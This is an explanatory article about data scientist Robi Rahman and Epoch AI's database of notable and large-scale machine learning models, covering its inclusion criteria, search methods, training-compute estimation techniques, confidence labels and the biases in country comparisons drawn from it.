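# Robi Rahman and Epoch AI's database of notable and large-scale AI models

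## Robi Rahman's work and the growth of the database

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on the development of artificial intelligence. It keeps a public database of machine learning models going back to 1950. Each row lists a model's developer, its release date, its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the amount of data and the chips used to train it, and how much computation the training took. In November 2026 Epoch had records for 3,731 models, 1,429 of which included a figure for training computation. Robi Rahman, a data scientist, helped expand and maintain the database while he worked at Epoch. He was also first author of the 2024 report that began Epoch's tracking of very large models.

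Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The total covers the run that produced the finished model and leaves out experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which describes the early dataset, explains that researchers rarely report how much compute these used.

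Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, estimate that a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at the cloud rental prices of December 2023. According to hardware figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Colossus, a machine built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 chips, and one of them performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, one chip would take about eight years to reach 10^23 FLOP, and all 200,000 together would take about twenty minutes. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five thousand times as much compute as a 10^23 FLOP run.

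Training compute is worth recording because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, and it is easier to measure than data or algorithms, the other two usual ingredients of progress. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) therefore used it as a stand-in for progress in the field in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Lawmakers later adopted the same measure, using compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law or guideline places a model in a regulated class. Rahman and his co-authors gave two such rules, the US executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, as their motive for tracking large models. The EU attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the GPT-3 scale.

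### From 139 systems to 3,731 models

The database began as a list of model sizes. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón read through hundreds of technical papers and compiled parameter counts for 139 systems. Sevilla (2021) linked to the work on 1 July in *Parameter counts in Machine Learning* and called it the biggest public dataset of its kind that he knew of. The three chose parameters partly because papers usually report them. In the write-up, Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, they acknowledged that their criteria were subjective and that the selection leaned toward academic work, papers in English and systems they personally found impressive. They offered five dollars for every mistake found or system added, and they wanted to record compute and dataset size next.

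*Three Eras*, published in February 2022, covered training compute. The main earlier analysis, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018, used about 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues used 123 systems and found slower growth. Compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law (the observation that chip density doubles about every two years), and about every six months after that. They also proposed a separate trend of very large models, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, in which compute was far higher but doubled only about every ten months.

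They were rightly unsure about that last trend. It rested on fewer than twenty models, which they had picked out by intuition and justified statistically afterwards. They acknowledged that the slower growth might be noise, and in hindsight it probably was. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year from 2020 onward, doubling every 5.2 months. The two figures cover different sets of models, but the later one shows no clear slowdown among the largest models.

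Rahman was not an author of the 2021 or the 2022 work. When Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues analysed parameter counts again in 2022, in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, the dataset had 237 milestone systems. On 25 October 2023, Rahman and Sevilla reported in *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* that the team had added or edited data for over 400 systems. In the preceding six months, it had added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates. The database now had more than 700 notable models, and Epoch AI reported users at *The Economist*, *Time*, Our World in Data, the Brookings Institution and the AI company Anthropic.

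Before the report of 5 April 2024, the team added models to the database because someone judged them important. For the report, Rahman, Owen and You instead tried to find every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, regardless of importance. They identified 81 such models and another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had not published enough information to confirm it.

On 19 June 2024 Epoch AI put both collections on a single website, its data hub, with charts and documentation. Epoch reported that the hub contained over 800 notable models and over 180 large-scale ones. The large-scale count very likely includes both confirmed and unconfirmed models, which had already totalled 167 in April (81 confirmed and 86 unconfirmed), so the collection probably did not double in the intervening eleven weeks.

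The later totals also call for caution, because they include models that are neither notable nor especially large, which Epoch's researchers came across in other projects, for example on AI in biology. On 22 July 2025 Epoch AI expanded the documentation from notable models to all models in the database. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave the total as over 3,000 by September 2025, and its *AI models* gave it as over 3,500 by July 2026. Of the 3,731 models in November 2026, only 1,128 met one of the criteria for notability, and 521 were, or may have been, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Growth since the October 2023 announcement is better measured by comparing the 700 models announced then with the 1,128 notable ones. That gives an increase of around 60 percent in three years, whereas the headline totals suggest a fivefold increase.

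### Who did what

The April 2024 report has unusually specific credits. Rahman, Josh You, David Owen and Ben Cottier searched for the models. Josh You, Bartosz Podkanowicz and Rahman estimated the training compute of the models found. Rahman, Owen and Josh You wrote the article. The credits don't break down the 81 estimates by person, so an outsider cannot tell how many were Rahman's.

Many more people contributed to the database as a whole. Owen and Rahman wrote the documentation, which defines each field and explains how to fill it in. It lists 32 people who collected data, including Owen and Rahman. The guidance on estimating compute, parameters and dataset sizes originated in earlier documents by Rahman and the six people who wrote the *Three Eras* paper.

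Rahman also helped document two related Epoch datasets. He and Owen wrote the documentation for the database of machine learning chips, and he and three co-authors wrote the documentation for the data on GPU clusters, the large groups of chips on which developers train models. These datasets matter to the models database because a compute estimate often starts from the number and type of chips a developer used.

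### Analyses built on the data

Rahman also co-wrote several studies that use or extend these records. One examines how well developers used their compute, which a compute figure doesn't show. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), with Rahman as fifth of nine authors, asked how much of the improvement in language models came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. They gathered test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of text. The results measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

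Their starting point was a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. They also assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data worth more every year, at a steady exponential rate. Fitting the equation to the test results, they found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, the improvement in methods was equivalent to having 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more to progress than better methods did.

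The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large in their data, and they warned that some innovations help only in big models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives that warning more weight. At a small scale of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade could be as little as twentyfold. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs (an older type of neural network) to transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20 percent. A steady halving would mean similar gains next year, while gains that come mostly from rare changes of architecture could stall for years and then jump. The eight-month figure seems safest as an average over one decade of models near the frontier, and seems a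 poor guide to what a small model can gain.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from April 2025, examined how fast the largest AI supercomputers were growing and who owned them. Rahman was third of four authors and the contact person for the dataset. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, using automated web searches, company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and Epoch's notable models data. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Performance doubled every nine months, about equally from more chips and from better ones. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

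The team estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs on record. Since then, the largest systems have, if anything, grown faster than the earlier trend of doubling every nine months. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, mostly Nvidia H100s. In November 2026 the largest data center known to Epoch, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. This was more than a sevenfold increase in twenty months, while the trend would have given less than a fivefold one. Chips' performance per dollar has also improved faster than the rate in the title of Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch's current figure, calculated from what buyers spend on AI chips, is 49 percent a year since 2023.

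The study closest to the models database is about money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, asked how quickly the price of a leading training run was climbing. They began with the 796 notable models then on record and narrowed them to 41 that had been among the top ten by training compute at release. A developer keeps its chips after a run ends, so charging the full purchase price to one model would overstate the cost. Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value the hardware lost in the meantime, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year as better ones arrive:

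cost of hardware ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ hours in a year) × yearly rate of loss

This method puts the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million, compared with $800 million to buy the hardware outright.

Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, the team repeated the analysis with cloud rental prices. Individual costs were about twice as high, but the growth rate was nearly the same, at 2.5. The trend is therefore much more certain than the cost of any one model. It does depend somewhat on Google's in-house chips, whose value the team had to estimate because Google does not sell them. Without the models trained on those chips, costs grew by a factor of close to 3 per year. Epoch's figure in November 2026 is 3.5. The paper's forecast that the largest runs would cost over a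 billion dollars by 2027 was based on the slower rate of 2.4.

This study also linked Rahman to the Stanford AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The Index funded the work with a grant, two of its staff were co-authors, and its 2024 edition was the first to publish the cloud-price estimates. Rahman listed both Epoch and Stanford as his affiliations on the paper. The Index has continued to use Epoch's database, including in the section on notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

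Rahman was still at Epoch when the supercomputer study came out in April 2025. By May 2026 he had joined the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's staff page *Robi Rahman* listed him then as a Data Scientist, and by August MIRI listed him as a Senior Data Scientist. At MIRI he still studies the inputs and development of advanced AI systems.

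## How models are found and sorted

According to *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's documentation, a model must meet three criteria to enter the database. There must be reliable evidence that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must learn from data, which excludes hand-written algorithms, and someone must have trained it. Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, because sources confirm that it existed even though it has no paper. Epoch leaves out *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, a historically significant work from the same line of research, because it is entirely theoretical.

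Developers often release one model in several sizes. Epoch prefers to record the version that used the most compute, and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right.

A model in the database counts as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
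- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance
- historical significance
- a decision by Epoch staff that the model is at least as notable as the others

The cost threshold changes with the cost of the most advanced models. In September 2025 Epoch AI said these models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. One percent of $300 million, for example, is $3 million, so the $1 million floor probably no longer affects which new models qualify.

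State-of-the-art performance takes more work to check. Epoch wants good reason to believe that a model was the best at the time at a task of genuine interest, and normally looks for a top score on a recognized benchmark. A benchmark qualifies if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. GraphCast, a weather prediction model, had no standalone benchmark, so they accepted a comparison with other models on a weather database.

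Epoch acknowledges that historical significance and staff discretion are matters of judgment. Many early neural networks performed worse than rival methods but influenced later work, and Epoch looks for signs of this influence in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models. Staff may also select a model that does an important task unusually cheaply, even if others do it better.

Epoch AI has published conflicting versions of two definitions. One is the citation bar, which was 5,000 in its documentation in June 2026 but still 1,000 on its main data page in November. The documentation's *Changelog* doesn't record a change to the bar, so an outsider can't tell which figure staff applied to an older paper with, for example, 2,000 citations.

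The other conflict is over the definition of frontier models, the largest models by training compute when released. In June 2026 Epoch AI defined them as the top 10. By late November *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, defined them as the top 5, and 138 models qualified. Epoch probably narrowed the definition in between, so charts of frontier models from the spring and the autumn may not cover the same models.

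### A fixed line at 10^23 FLOP

A model is large-scale if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP. Applying this threshold requires no judgment about the model's importance, but someone has to estimate the compute, often from incomplete information.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as models grow. Rahman and colleagues calculated in April 2024 that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the large-scale threshold, would use over 1,000 times less compute than the largest models by 2026. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, at about 500 times, based on Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026.

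A model can easily be large-scale without being notable, or the reverse. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs too little to meet the cost criterion for notability, so a chatbot trained with that much compute is large-scale but not notable if it has few users and no record scores. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator is notable for its historical importance, although its training compute was far below the large-scale threshold.

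### The 2024 search

To find every model above the threshold, Rahman and colleagues started with benchmarks, because developers routinely test their models on them and the models with the most training compute tend to score best. On Papers With Code, a site that collected machine learning papers with their code and test results, the team examined the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submitted results, and every model on the site with at least 1 billion parameters. On Hugging Face, where developers share the weights (trained parameters) of their models, they looked for models with at least 1 billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also searched Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes; a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers; and two leaderboards for performance in Chinese, SuperCLUE and OpenCompass.

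They then searched the web in 15 languages other than English, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Korean. They used the most popular search engine for each language, which was Google except for Chinese (Baidu), Russian (Yandex) and Korean (Naver). They searched for three to six AI keywords per language and read the top 100 results for each, going back to 2020, for a total of between 4,500 and 9,000 results.

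Baidu was one of the most productive sources. The team used Google Translate to put terms such as "trillion parameter" into Chinese, searched Baidu for them, and noted every AI model that came up. They found many large models that they had never heard of. Searches of the academic literature found no large models that the other methods had missed.

The search could not cover every model. Security companies such as Darktrace rarely publish technical details. Outsiders also can't always tell whether a product has its own model. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, for example, might have been a custom model or might have run on one of OpenAI's. Developers may also train large models without announcing them, and Rahman and colleagues had no estimate of how many.

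The team put models without a compute estimate, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, in a separate table of unconfirmed large-scale models, because leaving them out would have made the list misleading. They started with models in the database from 2022 or later that had no compute figure. They removed any known to have fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion training data points, and any made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. They then checked the hardware and capabilities of the rest by hand and dropped those that had probably used less than 10^23 FLOP.

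The size limit suited the models of 2024 better than it would suit today's. A model with 3 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), by the usual rule of thumb explained in the next section. Stanford HAI reports that leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed 10^23 FLOP, but the 2024 filter would wrongly exclude it if its developer disclosed only the parameter count.

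After the report, the team planned to keep looking for models with an automated search of AI news, covering five of the 15 languages each month so that each language came up every three months. Epoch now runs an automated search every week through Google's search API, and staff also add models by hand. Epoch doesn't specify on its data page which languages the weekly search covers. In 2024, a search engine other than Google had worked very well for finding Chinese models. Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks of release, while less prominent ones can take months.

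### Findings and shifting counts

As of April 2024, 69 of the 81 confirmed models were language models and 5 more combined language with images. Organizations in the United States had developed 43, those in China 19 and those in the United Kingdom 6, all from DeepMind. Companies had built 71 without academic partners, and universities had built only 2. Anyone could download the weights of 38 models. Of these, 86 percent had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, the lower end of the range, and the largest, Falcon-180B, had used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. Including the 86 unconfirmed models changed the overall pattern little, although Anthropic and Alibaba moved up the ranking of developers.

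Epoch counted 521 large-scale models in November 2026, roughly three times the 167 in April 2024. Both counts include unconfirmed models. Comparing 521 with only the 81 models confirmed in April 2024 would overstate the growth as more than sixfold. There are still more than twice as many notable models as large-scale ones, partly because the notable class goes back to the 1950s.

Counts of the models above the line in 2020 disagree. Rahman and colleagues give 11 in their summary and 2 in the body of the report, while Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a data page updated that October, gives 5. The 2 probably covers only models published in 2020, while the 5 is a running total. The two models from 2020 seem to be Google's chatbot Meena and GPT-3. Adding the two DeepMind Go programs that crossed the line in 2017 brings the total to 4, and Epoch may have found a fifth by October 2024.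 The 11 fits neither way of counting and looks like a mistake.

The October page has other mistakes. Epoch listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 unconfirmed ones, but described all 221 as having "known compute". Under a heading about almost half of the models having downloadable weights, the page gives the number as 0, presumably because an automatic figure failed to load.

Changes in how Epoch classifies models can also look like changes in how many models a country produces. In October 2024 Epoch credited the European Union with 14 large-scale models and the United Kingdom with 6. By September 2025 it credited them with 45 and 41. British developers are unlikely to have produced 35 large models in eleven months. In its April 2024 report, Epoch had counted Google DeepMind's models as multinational. Google DeepMind was formed in 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google's AI division.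 Epoch may since have started crediting its models to the United Kingdom, which would explain much of the increase.

### Comparing countries

The Stanford AI Index uses the notable list to compare countries. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the edition published on 13 April 2026, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The Index credits a country if at least one author of the paper introducing a model works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. Epoch AI's own chart of Chinese models instead includes a model if at least one of the organizations behind it has its headquarters in China.

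South Korea's government immediately publicized its third place, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026). Ten days after publication, the country's science ministry announced that the count of its models was too low. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that the ministry had asked for further checks and that Stanford would raise the count from five to eight. Stanford then reissued the chapter with newer Epoch data, and other countries' counts rose too.

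| Notable models released in 2025 | Data of 12 February 2026 | Data of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| All models | 95 | 102 |

The three countries together gained 17 models, but the total rose by only 7, so most of the change probably came from Epoch adding or correcting countries for models already on the list, or from models counted under more than one country.

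The revision also contradicts one of the chapter's main findings. Stanford HAI had written that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, which matched the first version's totals of 95 and 98. The revised version puts the 2025 total at 102, four more than in 2024, but still includes the sentence about a decline.

Comparing one year's edition with the next is even riskier. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 to 30. The 15 was the previous edition's count for 2024, according to Fudan University's summary. But the 2026 edition reported that releases had fallen in every major region, including China, so its own count of Chinese models for 2024 must have been above 30. The apparent doubling came from models added to the database after the earlier edition was published.

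These tallies matter politically, at least in South Korea. In August 2026 the science ministry announced that all four teams in its national AI model project had models on Epoch's notable list. The law firm Shin & Kim calls the list a leading measure of how competitive countries and companies are in AI in *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). A government that cares about its ranking has good reason to report missing models, which other governments may not bother to do.

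### Selection bias

The list may favor models that are easy to notice because they are widely cited, are covered in English, or have developers who disclose a lot about them. If so, the Index partly measures how visible models are.

Counting citations probably causes less bias among recent models than among older, academic work. A model released in 2025 has had little time to collect 5,000 citations, so most of that year's entries presumably qualified through performance, cost or use. The rules for recognized benchmarks may matter more now. A test in Korean or Arabic is less likely to qualify if few researchers cite it or submit results to it, and the best model on it is then less likely to count as state of the art.

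There is better evidence for a language bias. The Baidu searches found many models that Epoch's earlier methods had missed, and South Korea's count rose by 60 percent after someone asked. Epoch would point to its 15-language search and its use of Chinese leaderboards. These efforts help, but they were aimed at large models, so a small model that set a record in a less-studied field could still be missed. A later search for models above 10^25 FLOP also used such leaderboards, but Epoch exhaustively reviewed recent releases from only seven developers, six of them American, because it knew they had enough chips to train at that scale. It checked others more briefly.

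A list that depended heavily on disclosure would, if anything, miss more American models than Chinese ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts and dataset sizes for several of their largest models. Chinese developers have been more open with their weights. In April 2024 the public could download 12 of the 19 confirmed Chinese large-scale models, compared with 26 of the other 62.

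Epoch considers its database most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, and weaker for specialized fields such as audio. Coverage is fair from 2010 to 2018 and sparse before 2010. The 215 models from before 2010 come mainly from textbooks and reviews. Stanford HAI also warns that the list is "not a census" of AI models.

The finding that the United States led China in notable models in 2025 looks secure. Both counts rose by about a sixth in the April revision, which left the ratio between them at roughly 1.7 to 1. The lead would disappear only if Epoch had missed 24 Chinese models and no American ones. The lower rankings are much less secure, because the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong each have a single model in the revised edition, and Singapore did not appear in the first version.

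## How training compute is estimated

Sometimes a developer publishes a model's training compute, as Inflection AI did when it announced Inflection-2, and Epoch's staff copy the figure into the database. Few developers do this, so the staff usually have to estimate the compute from other details. According to *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's documentation, they prefer to count the operations from the model's size and training data (operation counting) rather than work from the chips and the training time (the hardware method). When details for both methods are scarce, they can infer the compute from test scores (benchmark imputation).

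A published figure may need converting, because some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch counts it as two, as chip makers usually do when stating speeds, so copying such a figure unchanged would halve the estimate. Epoch also gives operations on 16-bit and 32-bit numbers the same weight, although chips handle 16-bit numbers faster.

### Operation counting and the hardware method

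During training, a language model makes a forward pass over each token to predict what comes next. This takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much, which brings the total to 6:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × epochs

Training tokens are the tokens in the dataset, and epochs are the number of times the model goes through it. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B indicates 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, so using the total would overstate its compute tenfold.

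The rule approximates a count of the operations in every layer, which Epoch's staff can also do directly. Their worked example is the original transformer from *Attention Is All You Need*. A forward pass takes about 310 million FLOP per token, and training covered 7.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. Tripling the forward-pass total to include the backward pass gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, would give 9.6 × 10^18. Its estimate is higher mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which require no arithmetic. In models with many billions of parameters, such tables usually hold a small share of the total, so the rule is more accurate.

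The hardware method uses a different set of facts:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

"Chips" is the number of processors, and "time" is how many seconds they ran. "Peak speed" is the maximum FLOP per second for one chip in the number format used, and "utilization" is the share of that speed the run achieved. For iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, the developer reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, but did not report the number format. Epoch's staff assumed 30 percent utilization and 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second. The resulting estimate was 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

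Epoch prefers counting because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for data from other chips, and large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed. Developers rarely report the exact figure, and Epoch's main utilization field is filled in for only 63 of the 3,731 models in the database.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model it released in July 2023, to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens. Training took 1,720,320 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on Nvidia A100s, and Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 40 percent:

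Counting: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion × 1 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Hardware: 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimates are within 9 percent of each other, which is good evidence that Meta's figures for data and chip time are consistent and that 40 percent was a sensible guess. Any guess between 30 and 50 percent would have put the hardware estimate between 5.8 and 9.7 × 10^23, so the methods would still have agreed fairly well. The example is much less informative about models whose developers disclose neither the data nor the chip time.

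Epoch's record also lists a utilization of 41.9 percent for Llama 2-70B. With the same GPU-hours, that gives 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about halfway between the two estimates. Someone probably averaged the estimates and then calculated the utilization from the average. If so, some of the 63 utilization figures are not measurements.

### Inferring compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation relies on the tendency of models with more training compute to score higher. Epoch AI used it for leading language models from 2024 whose developers had disclosed too little for the other methods. The procedure was:

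1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
2. Keep only those known models that are at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning that they score at least as well for their compute.
3. For each benchmark, fit a curve that predicts the score from the compute.
4. Use each curve in reverse, to find the compute that matches the score of the model in question.
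5. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat near the lowest and highest scores and steep between them. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, the study behind this choice, favored simple curves because it had only tens of data points per task. In its simplest form, a sigmoid and its inverse are:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

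x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the score as a fraction, x is the logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the model scores one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The inverse is very sensitive at high scores. Raising the score from 97 to 99 percent changes x about 14 times as much as raising it from 50 to 52 percent, so a nearly solved benchmark is of little use for estimating compute. Taking the median prevents one such benchmark from determining the estimate.

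The fit includes only efficient models because training methods improve, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate a newer model's training compute.

To test the method, Epoch's staff hid the known compute of a model, estimated it from the other models, and compared the two figures. For Alibaba's Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the true value was 3.0 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24, nearly five times the true value of 1.0 × 10^24. The average error across all data points was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

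The error may well be larger for the models the method is meant for, those whose developers keep training compute secret, because the test could only use models with known compute. Epoch thought that several of these undisclosed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were probably more efficient than Llama 3, which would make the estimates too high. For the same reason, it did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others.

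Other evidence sometimes helps check an estimate. The imputed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the training cost paper estimated that run's cost at $40 million, so the compute and cost figures for Claude are at least compatible.

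Epoch did not use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering, and estimates from the curves would count this as training compute. For example, a commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis based on Epoch's data, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on a widely used index of AI ability.

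Imputed figures are also unsuitable for studying how scores depend on compute. They come from a curve that relates scores to compute, so a researcher who included them would partly rediscover Epoch's curve. The database has a field for the estimation method so that users can remove imputed figures.

### Confidence labels

Each confidence label stands for a 90 percent interval, a definition that Epoch adopted in June 2024:

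| Label | True value should lie within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Reported figures, or a guess only about utilization |
| Likely | 10 | A further important detail is missing |
| Speculative | about 31 | Credible ranges for unreported training time and hardware |

MedBERT, a medical language model, was reportedly trained for a week on one V100, but the number format was not reported. The format could change the compute estimate fourfold, so the estimate may fall in the Likely category. GPT-4's estimate is listed as Speculative in the documentation because OpenAI disclosed neither the hardware nor the training time, and the estimate relies on secondhand reports of both.

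The labels are broad categories, and the intervals can include implausible values. For GPT-4, a factor of 31 around the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The upper end is above Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI trained more than two years after GPT-4. Epoch's list of the largest models uses a different scale, on which GPT-4 is "low-precision", one step better than speculative.

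Each record has at most one confidence label, based on the least certain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring any that are blank. Of the 3,731 records, 3,535 have a label but only 1,429 have a compute figure, so a Confident label can refer to the parameter count alone.

### Missing figures and falling disclosure

Those 1,429 records are 38 percent of the database. By comparison, 64 percent of records include a parameter count, 32 percent the type of chip, 23 percent the number of chips and 15 percent the training time. The gaps are a problem mainly because they are concentrated among the largest recent models.

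*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Nine of the questions concern compute, including the chips, the energy and the total for the final training run. On average, the companies earned 26 percent of the points on these questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and Google and xAI earned one each. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute used in the final run. IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B at $2 million. The developers that disclosed the least made the models that Epoch believes used the most compute.

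The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions, made several others stricter and left only 9 unchanged, and the set of companies also changed. AI21 Labs is better evidence of a decline. It disclosed in 2024 that its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. Meta has also become less forthcoming since Llama 2. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

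In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, and warned that these figures probably understate real growth because the leading American developers had stopped reporting them. Training compute data is less affected because outsiders can estimate it in other ways.

These methods are less reliable for some countries than for others. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights and the size of their training data, so Epoch can count the operations used in training. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it often has to rely on test scores, hardware rumors or remarks about cost. For example, Anthropic's comments about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed Epoch to conclude only that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Stanford HAI therefore says that its comparison of American and Chinese training compute in recent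 years can't be fully substantiated.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training lowered the estimated total by about 1 percent.

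Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training methods used for reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. A model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be trained with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. This is Epoch's main explanation for why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times more than the one before.

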